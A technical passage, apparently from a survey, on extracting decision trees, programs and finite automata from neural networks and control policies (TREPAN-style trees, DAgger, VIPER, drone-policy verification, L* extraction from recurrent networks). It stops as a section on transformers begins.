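Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a richer model of the inputs. They fit a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians, which describes the data as K overlapping clusters:

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ)

Here φⱼ is the weight of cluster j, and each feature i follows a normal distribution within the cluster, with mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ. Features vary independently within a cluster, but differences between clusters can reproduce correlations. If one cluster has high incomes and large loans and another has low incomes and small loans, samples from the mixture will preserve the link between income and loan size.

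Their trees test one feature against one threshold at each node, so the path to a leaf reduces to a lower and an upper limit on each feature. The algorithm expands the tree as follows:

1. Multiply each cluster's weight by the probability that a point from the cluster falls within the limits, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted clusters have 60% and 20% of their points inside, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.
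2. Draw a cluster using the new weights, then draw each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits.
3. Repeat this n times, label the inputs by running the model, and find the split that most reduces impurity.
4. Expand the leaf whose best split gives the largest reduction.

The impurity of a leaf is its reach × (1 − Σ p²), where p is the share of each class at the leaf and the sum is over classes. A leaf with reach 0.2 and two equally common classes has an impurity of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. TREPAN ranks leaves by how much disagreement they contain, whereas this method first finds the best split for each leaf, then ranks the leaves by how much that split would reduce impurity.

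Direct sampling also takes less computation than Breiman and Shang's 1996 method for building "born-again" trees, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that miss the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches the leaf, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 useful examples.

Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples n grows, the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", which is the tree the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, a large enough n ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs drawn from the mixture. The proof assumes that the input distribution is continuous and bounded, that no two splits tie for best, and that the trees are complete to a fixed depth.

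The theorem therefore does not show how close the tree is to the network. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, and a tree with one split can agree with the network on at most 75% of inputs, however many samples are used. More splits approximate the diagonal in steps. Choosing splits greedily causes a separate problem on tasks like XOR, which have no useful first split. The theorem also gives no value for n, and it measures agreement on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real inputs.

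*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) works towards a guarantee about the black box itself. It uses "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a bound gives the number of labelled inputs needed to keep the error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Its bound covers trees that don't fit all their training labels, which is usual for small trees. The case study extracts trees from BERT-based language models to look for gender bias.

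In all twelve comparisons that Bastani and colleagues tabulate, their trees had higher fidelity than trees that the standard CART algorithm learned from relabelled training data. For classification, they report fidelity as an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For neural networks, the scores were 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on dermatology, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. Most of these differences are small, and the prostate data cover only 97 patients. The baselines also included born-again trees, rule lists and decision sets, but not TREPAN, so the results don't show how much the mixture improves fidelity over marginals.

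The trees can still be useful for finding faults in a network. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same three researchers trained ten neural networks to identify the origin of wines. Five had F₁ scores of at least 0.955, and the other five scored at most 0.741. Trees extracted from the weak networks nearly always tested the wine's chlorides, while trees from the strong ones never did.

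### Why extracted trees change between runs

Extracting a tree twice from the same network can give two different trees, because the random queries differ. A small change in the sample may alter the best test at the root, which changes the set of inputs that each test below it must split. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that an extracted tree may therefore depend more on the particular sample than on the network's structure.

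This can happen without any loss of fidelity, as the lender's network shows. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the network's three conditions are equally good choices for the root. A learner limited to one condition per node could start with any of them and build a tree that matches the network perfectly. A reader who assumed that the root condition was the most important would draw a different conclusion from each tree. An m-of-n test avoids the problem here by putting all three conditions in a single node.

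When two splits are close but not tied, enough queries will show which is better. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the gap between two splits quadruples the number of queries needed to tell them apart. No number of queries can settle an exact tie, so the convergence proof assumes there are no ties. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) also treats a stable structure as necessary for interpreting such trees, and studies when their splits converge.

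Bastani and colleagues measured stability by extracting ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and counting how often corresponding nodes had identical tests. The average rose from 52% with n = 2,000 to 67% with n = 20,000, so a third of the nodes still differed between runs even with ten times as many queries. For born-again trees, the average rose from 22% to 25%.

A less strict check is whether the same features recur across trees. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* describes an experiment in which a forest was deliberately trained with a feature that gave away the answer. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees, but at the root in only six. In another experiment, on student grades, each of ten trees was extracted from a different forest, and gender appeared in seven. The forests whose trees included gender depended on it more, with an average effect of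 0.49 grade points, compared with 0.25 for the other forests. Some of the variation between trees therefore reflected real differences between the models.

Surrogates can also differ in their predictions. If two surrogates each agree with a two-class network on 95% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on up to 10%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which used neural networks as surrogates instead of trees, found that competing surrogates could give different predictions for up to 10% of individuals in US census data, even though fidelity was above 91% on every task. A person asking about their own case could therefore get a different answer depending on which surrogate the auditor extracted.

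Other remedies change the kind of tree or how it is found. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that put a small additive model in each leaf instead of a constant, and stability is one of the criteria. Such a leaf can follow a gradual trend that would otherwise take many splits, but the reader must then interpret a formula in every leaf.

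A tree can also be learned without greedy search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews solvers that can find provably optimal decision trees but need much more computation. A solver that fits a tree to a network's outputs could handle XOR. The result would not necessarily be more stable, because several quite different trees may be optimal or nearly so.

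### Query-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to learn more from each query. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) encodes every possible tree of a given depth as a solution to one large logical formula. Each query rules out the trees that would have given a different answer, and the method uses approximate counts of the remaining trees to help choose queries. If every query halved the candidates, 20 queries would be enough to pick one tree out of a million. But the method assumes that the black box is itself a decision tree of the given form. A neural network rarely is, so its outputs could eventually rule out every candidate.

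A language model can also choose the queries. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used a language model to build surrogates for 32 clinical models, with a median of 12 tool calls each. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the original models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst in the same study. The average difference was largest for neural networks, at 0.269. For a patient whose risk the network puts at 50%, an error of that size would make the surrogate's estimate about 57% or 43%.

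More informative labels can also reduce the number of queries needed. An ordinary label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on, so a borderline approval and a clear one look the same. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) adds the input's distance from the boundary. This helps when the number of queries is small or moderate, but it often improves accuracy while reducing fidelity. That may suit someone replacing the original model, but not someone trying to explain it.

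*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves whole rule sets to match a network, whereas TREPAN adds one split at a time. On three clinical benchmarks, its rules were usually more accurate than rules that a similar method evolved directly from the data, consistent with Craven and Shavlik's 1995 results. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar data. In a control setting, *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) deepens a tree only where a language model's answer contradicts one of the tree's rules.

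*ReasonX* (2026) addresses the weakness of average scores more directly. It fits a tree to a model's outputs and lets the user query the tree with logical constraints, for example to ask what would have to change for a refused applicant to be approved. It then uses the original model to compute the fidelity of each rule in its answers. Running the tree and the original model on the applicant's details would show whether they agree about the refusal. A rule such as "approved if there is no missed payment" also covers other inputs, so checking it requires running the original model on those as well.

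## Turning control policies into trees and programs

A policy is a function that maps the state an agent observes to the action it takes. A network that steers a car is one example. Each of its actions helps to determine its next input, whereas a classifier's answer about one loan applicant has no effect on who applies next. Researchers usually train policy networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward.

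Suppose a decision tree agrees with the steering network on 99% of the states the network encounters. In one of the remaining states, the tree steers slightly too far left, which puts the car closer to the verge than it ever got under the network's control. The tree has no training examples from that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

### How errors grow over an episode

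Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on the damage. An episode, meaning one run of the task, lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If a copy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the states that the expert visits, then the expected total costs J satisfy

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

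One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can affect. If inputs didn't depend on earlier outputs, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows quadratic growth can occur. A predictor receives the correct previous output during training but its own previous output when it is used. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if its inputs were independent. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7, because one wrong output leads to more wrong outputs after it.

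More data from the expert won't fix this, since an expert that never gets near the verge never demonstrates how to get away from it. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing states by putting the copy in control:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy to them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it visits.
3. Label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken.
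4. Add the new examples to the old ones, fit a new copy to all of them, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best in validation.

Step 3 is laborious when the expert is a person. In policy extraction the expert is a network, so labeling takes as little effort as it does for TREPAN. But TREPAN draws its queries from a model of the data, whereas DAgger gets them by running the surrogate.

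The bound for DAgger is J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the lowest disagreement that any copy of the permitted kind could achieve on the states visited during training. u is the most that a single wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the uTε term grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which decision trees don't have.

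Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person as the expert. A copy trained only on the person's laps kept falling off no matter how much data it had, because the laps were all very similar. DAgger's copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A copy trained only on the program's play got stuck when it ended up right against an obstacle. DAgger's copy learned to get free.

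### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger counts all disagreements equally, although many of them hardly matter. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to produce decision trees, gives each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the network after that. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the network from s onward. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state.

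In the video game Pong, the paddle can move up, move down or stay. While the ball is far away, the three actions might lead to expected scores of 20.0, 19.9 and 19.8, so the weight is 0.2. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the expected scores might be 20, 12 and 12, so the weight is 8 and the state counts 40 times as much.

VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the network for a number of episodes and record each state with the network's action.
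2. Add these examples to a pool.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, picking each example with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the training set with CART.
5. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the network's actions, and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the best tree.

For policy networks that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as the Q-value. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers its chosen action to its least likely one. This is a good guide to how much harm a mistake would do only if the network is more confident in states where mistakes do more harm.

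Bastani and colleagues give an example of why plain fidelity is a poor target for control. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. Going down at one spot near the left end earns the largest reward, and reaching the right end earns slightly less. The network moves the agent left and then down at that spot. A policy that always goes left matches the network at every step except the move down but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right differs from the network almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

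Weighting also made the trees much smaller. In Bastani and colleagues' tests on Atari Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs instead of pixels, the weighted tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. However, VIPER has no performance guarantee, because its tree learner doesn't meet the assumptions behind the DAgger bound.

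The trees were meant to be verified, and this is what the researchers proved about them:

| Task | Tree | Property proved | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far a state can shift before the action changes | Checked at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes before repair | The paddle never misses the ball | Ball starts in the top half, with a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up | First ten steps, linear approximation of the physics |
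| Cart-pole, in place | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | The system settles at its balance point | Starts very close to balance, approximate physics |

In cart-pole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The tree in the last row came from a conventional controller. Neither the neural network for that task nor the tree extracted from it was stable.

The toy Pong proof is the most substantial. The tree's comparisons divide the possible states into regions, and within each region the ball and paddle move according to a linear formula. The Z3 solver can therefore search for a starting state with the ball in the top half from which it fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the ball always returns and the game never ends.

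The tree had played 50 test games perfectly, but the solver found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the side of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad and corrected the action there by adding a node at the top of the tree. Making the paddle longer also worked. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, so extraction had introduced the fault. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults, so the guarantee applies only if the tree is the controller.

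The trees get large on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues didn't verify this tree.

Imitating a network may be the wrong approach when the tree has to be small. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) argue that a small tree can't represent a complex policy, and that imitation wastes nodes on states the tree will never reach. Instead of imitating a network, they use an optimisation solver to find the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. Trees with seven decision nodes came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 environments. The solver needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which limits it to fairly small problems.

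### Searching for a program with a network as guide

An ordinary decision tree compares current readings with cut-offs and returns the action stored at a leaf. A program can also calculate its action from a formula, which can include past readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents a policy language with two operations for using past readings. "Peek" retrieves a reading from a chosen time step, and "fold" combines a series of readings, for instance by adding up the last five. A tree could use such a sum only if someone supplied it as an extra input, and the tree would still have to approximate a smooth formula in steps.

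The space of possible programs is enormous, so the user supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search considers. For a car-racing simulator, Verma and colleagues allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. One program that the search found sets the acceleration to

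3.97 × (g − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of g − r) + 48.79 × (previous r − r)

where r is the engine-speed reading. The target g is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. At a steady reading of 0.42, the output is about 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere, so the car speeds up only when it is centred. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

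The search starts from a trained network and a rough program that imitates it. Each round generates programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. That program then drives a lap, and the search adds the states encountered, with the network's action for each, to the data used for comparison, as DAgger does. The search stops when the program's reward no longer improves. Closeness to the network only guides the search, which aims for a program that earns a high reward.

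Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average lap times on two tracks, and "none" means that 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.3 | 1:49.7 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.6 | 2:38.9 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.6 | 2:45.1 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07.1 | none |
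| Program without DAgger-style relabelling | none | none |
| Program without a sketch | none | none |

Relabelling was essential on both tracks, which fits the theory. The if-statements made little difference, so most of the performance came from the formulas. The Aalborg program took about 45% longer per lap than the network.

But the programs were much more robust. Verma and colleagues tested the programs and the networks on four tracks that neither had trained on. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed every time. When the two sensors that the program uses failed half the time, the Speedway program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21 metres. This robustness makes the programs attractive replacements for the networks, but they explain the networks poorly because they don't reproduce the crashes.

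Verma and colleagues proved limits on how abruptly a program's actions can change when its readings are nearly steady. They also proved overall bounds on the actions, but the simulator already clips actions to a narrower range. The network was too large for the verification tools of the time.

### Which kind of policy to extract

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared policy types on a much larger scale. They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 policies for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of features) and small neural networks. They count even a small network written out as Python arithmetic as a "program", so only some of the programs are symbolic in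 any useful sense.

Researchers compared readability without human readers by rewriting every policy as plain Python with all operations in sequence. They used the time the code took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently, because a deep tree is long to read but each decision follows only one path. Trees were more readable than small networks by running time, but the networks were sometimes more readable by size.

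DAgger clearly beat imitation trained only on states the expert visited, on the classic control and robot tasks. On Atari, the DAgger variant that uses VIPER's weights did best. No policy type was best overall: small networks tended to score higher on classic control and trees on Atari. On the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, no distilled policy reached the score that counts as solving it. The study's interpretability measures agree with earlier user studies in some respects, but Kohler and colleagues didn't test them on people, and a computer's running time is at best a rough indicator of human effort.

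Another approach is to extract a large tree and then cut it down. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a manuscript still under revision, distilled networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On most tasks the trees scored about as well as the networks. The exceptions included HalfCheetah, where the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898, and Walker2d, where the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. On one version of LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, the tree scored higher than its network (233 compared with 149).

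They compared three ways to prune. One limits the tree's depth, and another removes splits in regions where nearly all examples already have the same action. The third, their own, removes the nodes the policy visits least, then runs the policy again to check its reward. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries smaller batches. The check is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency, the kind of state VIPER's weight is designed to protect.

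Ringer and Tokic found that their method did best on most tasks, but the results for the continuous version of LunarLander are erratic:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

A 32-leaf tree that keeps 87% of the original tree's reward would be a good result, but the standard deviations range from 91 to 164, so some of the changes in reward may be noise. The pruning test also measures only reward, so the final tree could pass it and still behave quite differently from the network.

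### Verifying a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines extraction and verification for several agents at once. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to control simulated drones (five in the main experiments) that search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets. In each of up to 200 steps, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends nearby drones one of 128 possible messages.

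The choice of inputs made a large difference to fidelity. A drone's raw observation consists of 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity. Trees that used only these agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out examples. Farooq and Iqbal then added 50 hand-designed features in three groups:

- Spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 89.4%.
- Communication features, such as the messages received, raised it to 94.7%.
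- Task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%.

Farooq and Iqbal fitted the trees to 100,000 examples from 1,000 episodes and don't describe any DAgger-style rounds. With a maximum depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes. Few people could follow a tree that large, and Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees mainly as something to verify. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

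The next step was to translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. In the model, each drone usually takes its tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, at a rate that depends on how often the leaf is wrong on held-out data. A model of all the drones would be too large, so PRISM analyses them in pairs and uses statistics from simulated episodes to represent the others. The sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the team's collision probability, provided each pair's probability is correct.

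The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two failures concerned performance. The drones found all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and specialised in different roles in 68.8%, below the required 75%.

All of these results are about the trees. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound that would carry them over to the networks, but concede that it is too loose to be useful, so they ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes instead. They report this comparison for six of the 18 properties:

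| Property | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target found | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, and the networks did slightly better than the tree model on every row. This is encouraging evidence from testing, but it is not a proof, and it leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying in communication range. Farooq and Iqbal explain the larger gaps by where the disagreements occurred, with 68% in crowded areas and only 7% close to a possible collision.

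Two of their claims don't match their own numbers. They describe the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but each difference is larger than the margin printed beside it (0.6 points with a margin of 0.29, for example). For seven drones, they say the collision probability stays well below the 1% limit, but they also estimate that errors across the 21 pairs could add up to 1.68 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself.

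The results also assume that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could be safer or less safe, and they also recommend monitoring the drones in operation.

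## Extracting automata and programs from sequence models

Decision trees test a fixed set of features, but networks that process sentences or log files take inputs of any length. Researchers have therefore used other surrogates for these networks: finite automata for recurrent networks and, more recently, short programs for transformers.

### Automata and recurrent networks

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. It reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

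A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises exactly its strings. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000 form a regular language, which an automaton can recognise with four states: "no 0 just read", "one 0", "two 0s" and "failed". Each 0 moves the automaton to the next state and each 1 returns it to the first, but once it reaches "failed" it stays there. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in any state except "failed".

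A recurrent network works along similar lines. It keeps a vector of numbers h, its hidden state, and updates the vector with each symbol x:

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

A classifier turns a recurrent network's last hidden state into "accept" or "reject". Unlike the state of a finite automaton, the hidden state can take infinitely many values. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe such a network as a deterministic state machine that may be infinite. To extract a finite automaton, a method has to decide which hidden states to treat as the same.

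Extracting a finite automaton looks promising for some networks. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. But Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process.

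### Extraction by clustering hidden states

Omlin and Giles's method of 1996, as Weiss and colleagues describe it, lays a grid over the hidden states:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes.
2. Start in the box that contains the network's initial state. Feed the network each symbol in turn, and record which box it lands in.
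3. Do the same from every new box, letting the first hidden state found there stand for the whole box.
4. Turn each box into a state of the automaton. The state accepts if its representative does.

The number of possible boxes is q to the power of the number of hidden units. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with 8 hidden units. When q is 2, such a network has 256 possible boxes, and one with 50 hidden units has about a quadrillion.

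Later methods mostly group the hidden states that occur as the network processes a set of strings. A clustering algorithm such as k-means sorts the recorded states into K groups. The method then counts the transitions between groups, keeps the frequent ones, and merges groups that behave identically. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) uses a different algorithm, CrySSMEx, to extract state machines from a network trained on a language-prediction task.

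### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can return an automaton that isn't really in the network, because of sensitivity to initial conditions and the discrete measurements that extraction imposes on a continuous system. His targets included the extraction work that Giles and colleagues published in 1992.

A made-up network with a single hidden unit illustrates the measurement problem. Suppose h starts at 1, reading "a" halves it, reading "b" doubles it up to a maximum of 1, and the network accepts whenever h is above 0.75. In effect, h counts the a's that no b has cancelled yet, and this count has no upper limit. The automaton that comes out depends on where the observer cuts the range of h:

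- With one cut at 0.3, "a" takes h from 1 to 0.5, which is in the same box. The extracted automaton has one state and accepts everything.
- With one cut at 0.6, it has two states. It accepts "aab", although the network ends at 0.5 and rejects.
- With cuts at 0.3 and 0.6, it has three states. It gets "aab" right but wrongly accepts "aaabb".

Each automaton looks like a reasonable finding, but its number of states comes from the cuts.

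Sensitivity to initial conditions means small differences between states grow. Suppose each symbol doubles the hidden state h and drops the whole-number part. Hidden states of 0.30 and 0.31 then stay on the same side of 0.5 for five symbols and land on opposite sides at the sixth, so an automaton that merges them will be wrong about at least one.

One response was to make networks more like automata. Das and Mozer accepted that continuous hidden states are a poor match for a discrete machine, so their architecture, DOLCE, clusters the hidden states during training. It does this on the assumption that the task needs only finitely many states and that the network's states are noisy copies of them. This approach does not help with networks that have already been trained.

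Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered with experiments in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. They used the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that include the language of strings without 000. They trained second-order networks, which multiply inputs by hidden values, and ran 130 extractions per grammar, combining 10 random starting vectors with 13 values of K. The share of runs that recovered the correct automaton ranged from 50% to 100% and averaged 75%. The starting vector had a considerable effect when K was small but hardly any when K was large.

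This is only a partial answer. It shows that clustering usually works if the network has learned a regular language and K is large enough. But Wang and colleagues knew the correct automaton for each grammar and could check the result against it, which isn't possible with an unfamiliar network. Varying the starting vector also doesn't test whether nearby states drift apart later.

Another of their results gives Kolen some support. They flipped the labels of four training strings, retrained several kinds of network, and extracted automata with K set to 20. On grammar 7, one network was still 99% accurate, but the automaton agreed with it on only 40% of test strings, which is worse than random guessing. That figure comes from a single trial. Fidelity rose when they increased K, so the partition caused at least some of the disagreement.

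### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues don't fix the partition in advance. They use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from a "teacher" that can answer two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a given automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

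L* gives two strings separate states when some continuation leads to different answers. In the language of balanced parentheses, "(" and "((" need separate states because adding ")" balances the first but not the second. Once every state has a consistent transition for every symbol, L* makes an equivalence query. A counterexample provides a new continuation to test, which splits at least one state, and the process repeats.

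With a network as the teacher, membership queries are trivial, since the network just classifies the string. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher automaton, the abstraction, which they build from the network's hidden states. It begins with all hidden states in one cell. The search for a counterexample then goes like this:

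1. Explore the network's hidden states, shortest strings first, while running the L* automaton on the same strings. Note which L* state goes with each cell.
2. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
3. If one cell is paired with two L* states, find a continuation that separates those two states. Add it to the strings that led to the cell, and run the longer strings through the network.
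4. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on any of them, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on all of them, the cell has merged hidden states that the network treats differently, so split the cell and start again.
5. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the L* automaton.

Suppose the hidden states after "(" and "((" fall in the same cell. Appending ")" to each prefix gives "()" and "(()". If the network accepts only the first, the cell was too coarse. If it accepts both, the method has found both a counterexample and a mistake in the network.

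Ordinary splits add one cell at a time. To keep extraction from stopping too soon, the first split cuts the space along the 10 dimensions where the conflicting hidden states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells. The teacher also gets one accepted and one rejected string at the start.

This answers much of Kolen's objection. The method refines the partition only when the network's outputs require it, and every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network classifies actual strings. The observer's choice of partition can therefore no longer create states, though it can still cause the method to miss some. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random regular languages and recovered the exact target automaton from 36. In one other case, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. They state that acceptance doesn't guarantee equivalence.

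The method is also fast, recovering each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. On networks trained on more complex random languages, Omlin and Giles's grid hadn't produced a complete automaton after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

### Strings that the networks wrongly accepted

Weiss and colleagues' most interesting case is balanced parentheses with the letters a to z mixed in. They trained two common kinds of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,700 strings each, nested up to 11 deep, and both reached 100% accuracy on their training sets. Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, because an automaton would need another state for every extra level of nesting. L* therefore produced a series of automata, each correct to one more level than the last.

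The table compares the abstraction with random sampling as a way to find counterexamples, with a limit of 400 seconds for each extraction.

| | Abstraction | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GRU: agreement with the network on its training set | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| GRU: deepest nesting learned | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM: agreement with the network on its training set | 99.98% | 94.19% |
| LSTM: deepest nesting learned | 8 | 3 |

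Random sampling fails here because nested strings are rare. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random six-symbol string is "((()))" is about 1 in 482 million. Longer strings have more room for scattered parentheses, but most are unbalanced, and even a shallow automaton correctly rejects those.

For the GRU, the second-to-last counterexample from the abstraction was a deeply nested string with a "v" in the middle, which the network accepted even though its numbers of opening and closing parentheses were unequal. The search found this string in 10.7 seconds, while the random sampler found no such error. L* then produced an automaton that recognized balanced parentheses almost correctly. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to accidents of its training data.

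A second example shows how easily a wrong automaton could have passed. An LSTM trained on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between, was 100% accurate on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced exactly the automaton for this language, so the automaton must have agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. After another 85 seconds of searching, L* found that the network also accepted "aca11". An auditor who had stopped at perfect fidelity on the test set would have wrongly reported that the network had learned the intended language.

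The method is less useful for producing readable surrogates when a network has learned irregular behaviour. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, again with perfect training and test accuracy, wrongly accepted "25.net", which the method found within seconds. The automaton then grew to 134 states, with accuracy close to chance on the training set, and the extraction timed out. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so every irregularity in the network's behaviour adds states.

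### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer keeps a vector for every token (symbol) in the string, rather than a single hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the current position against itself and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Small feedforward networks called MLPs then transform each position's vector separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream.

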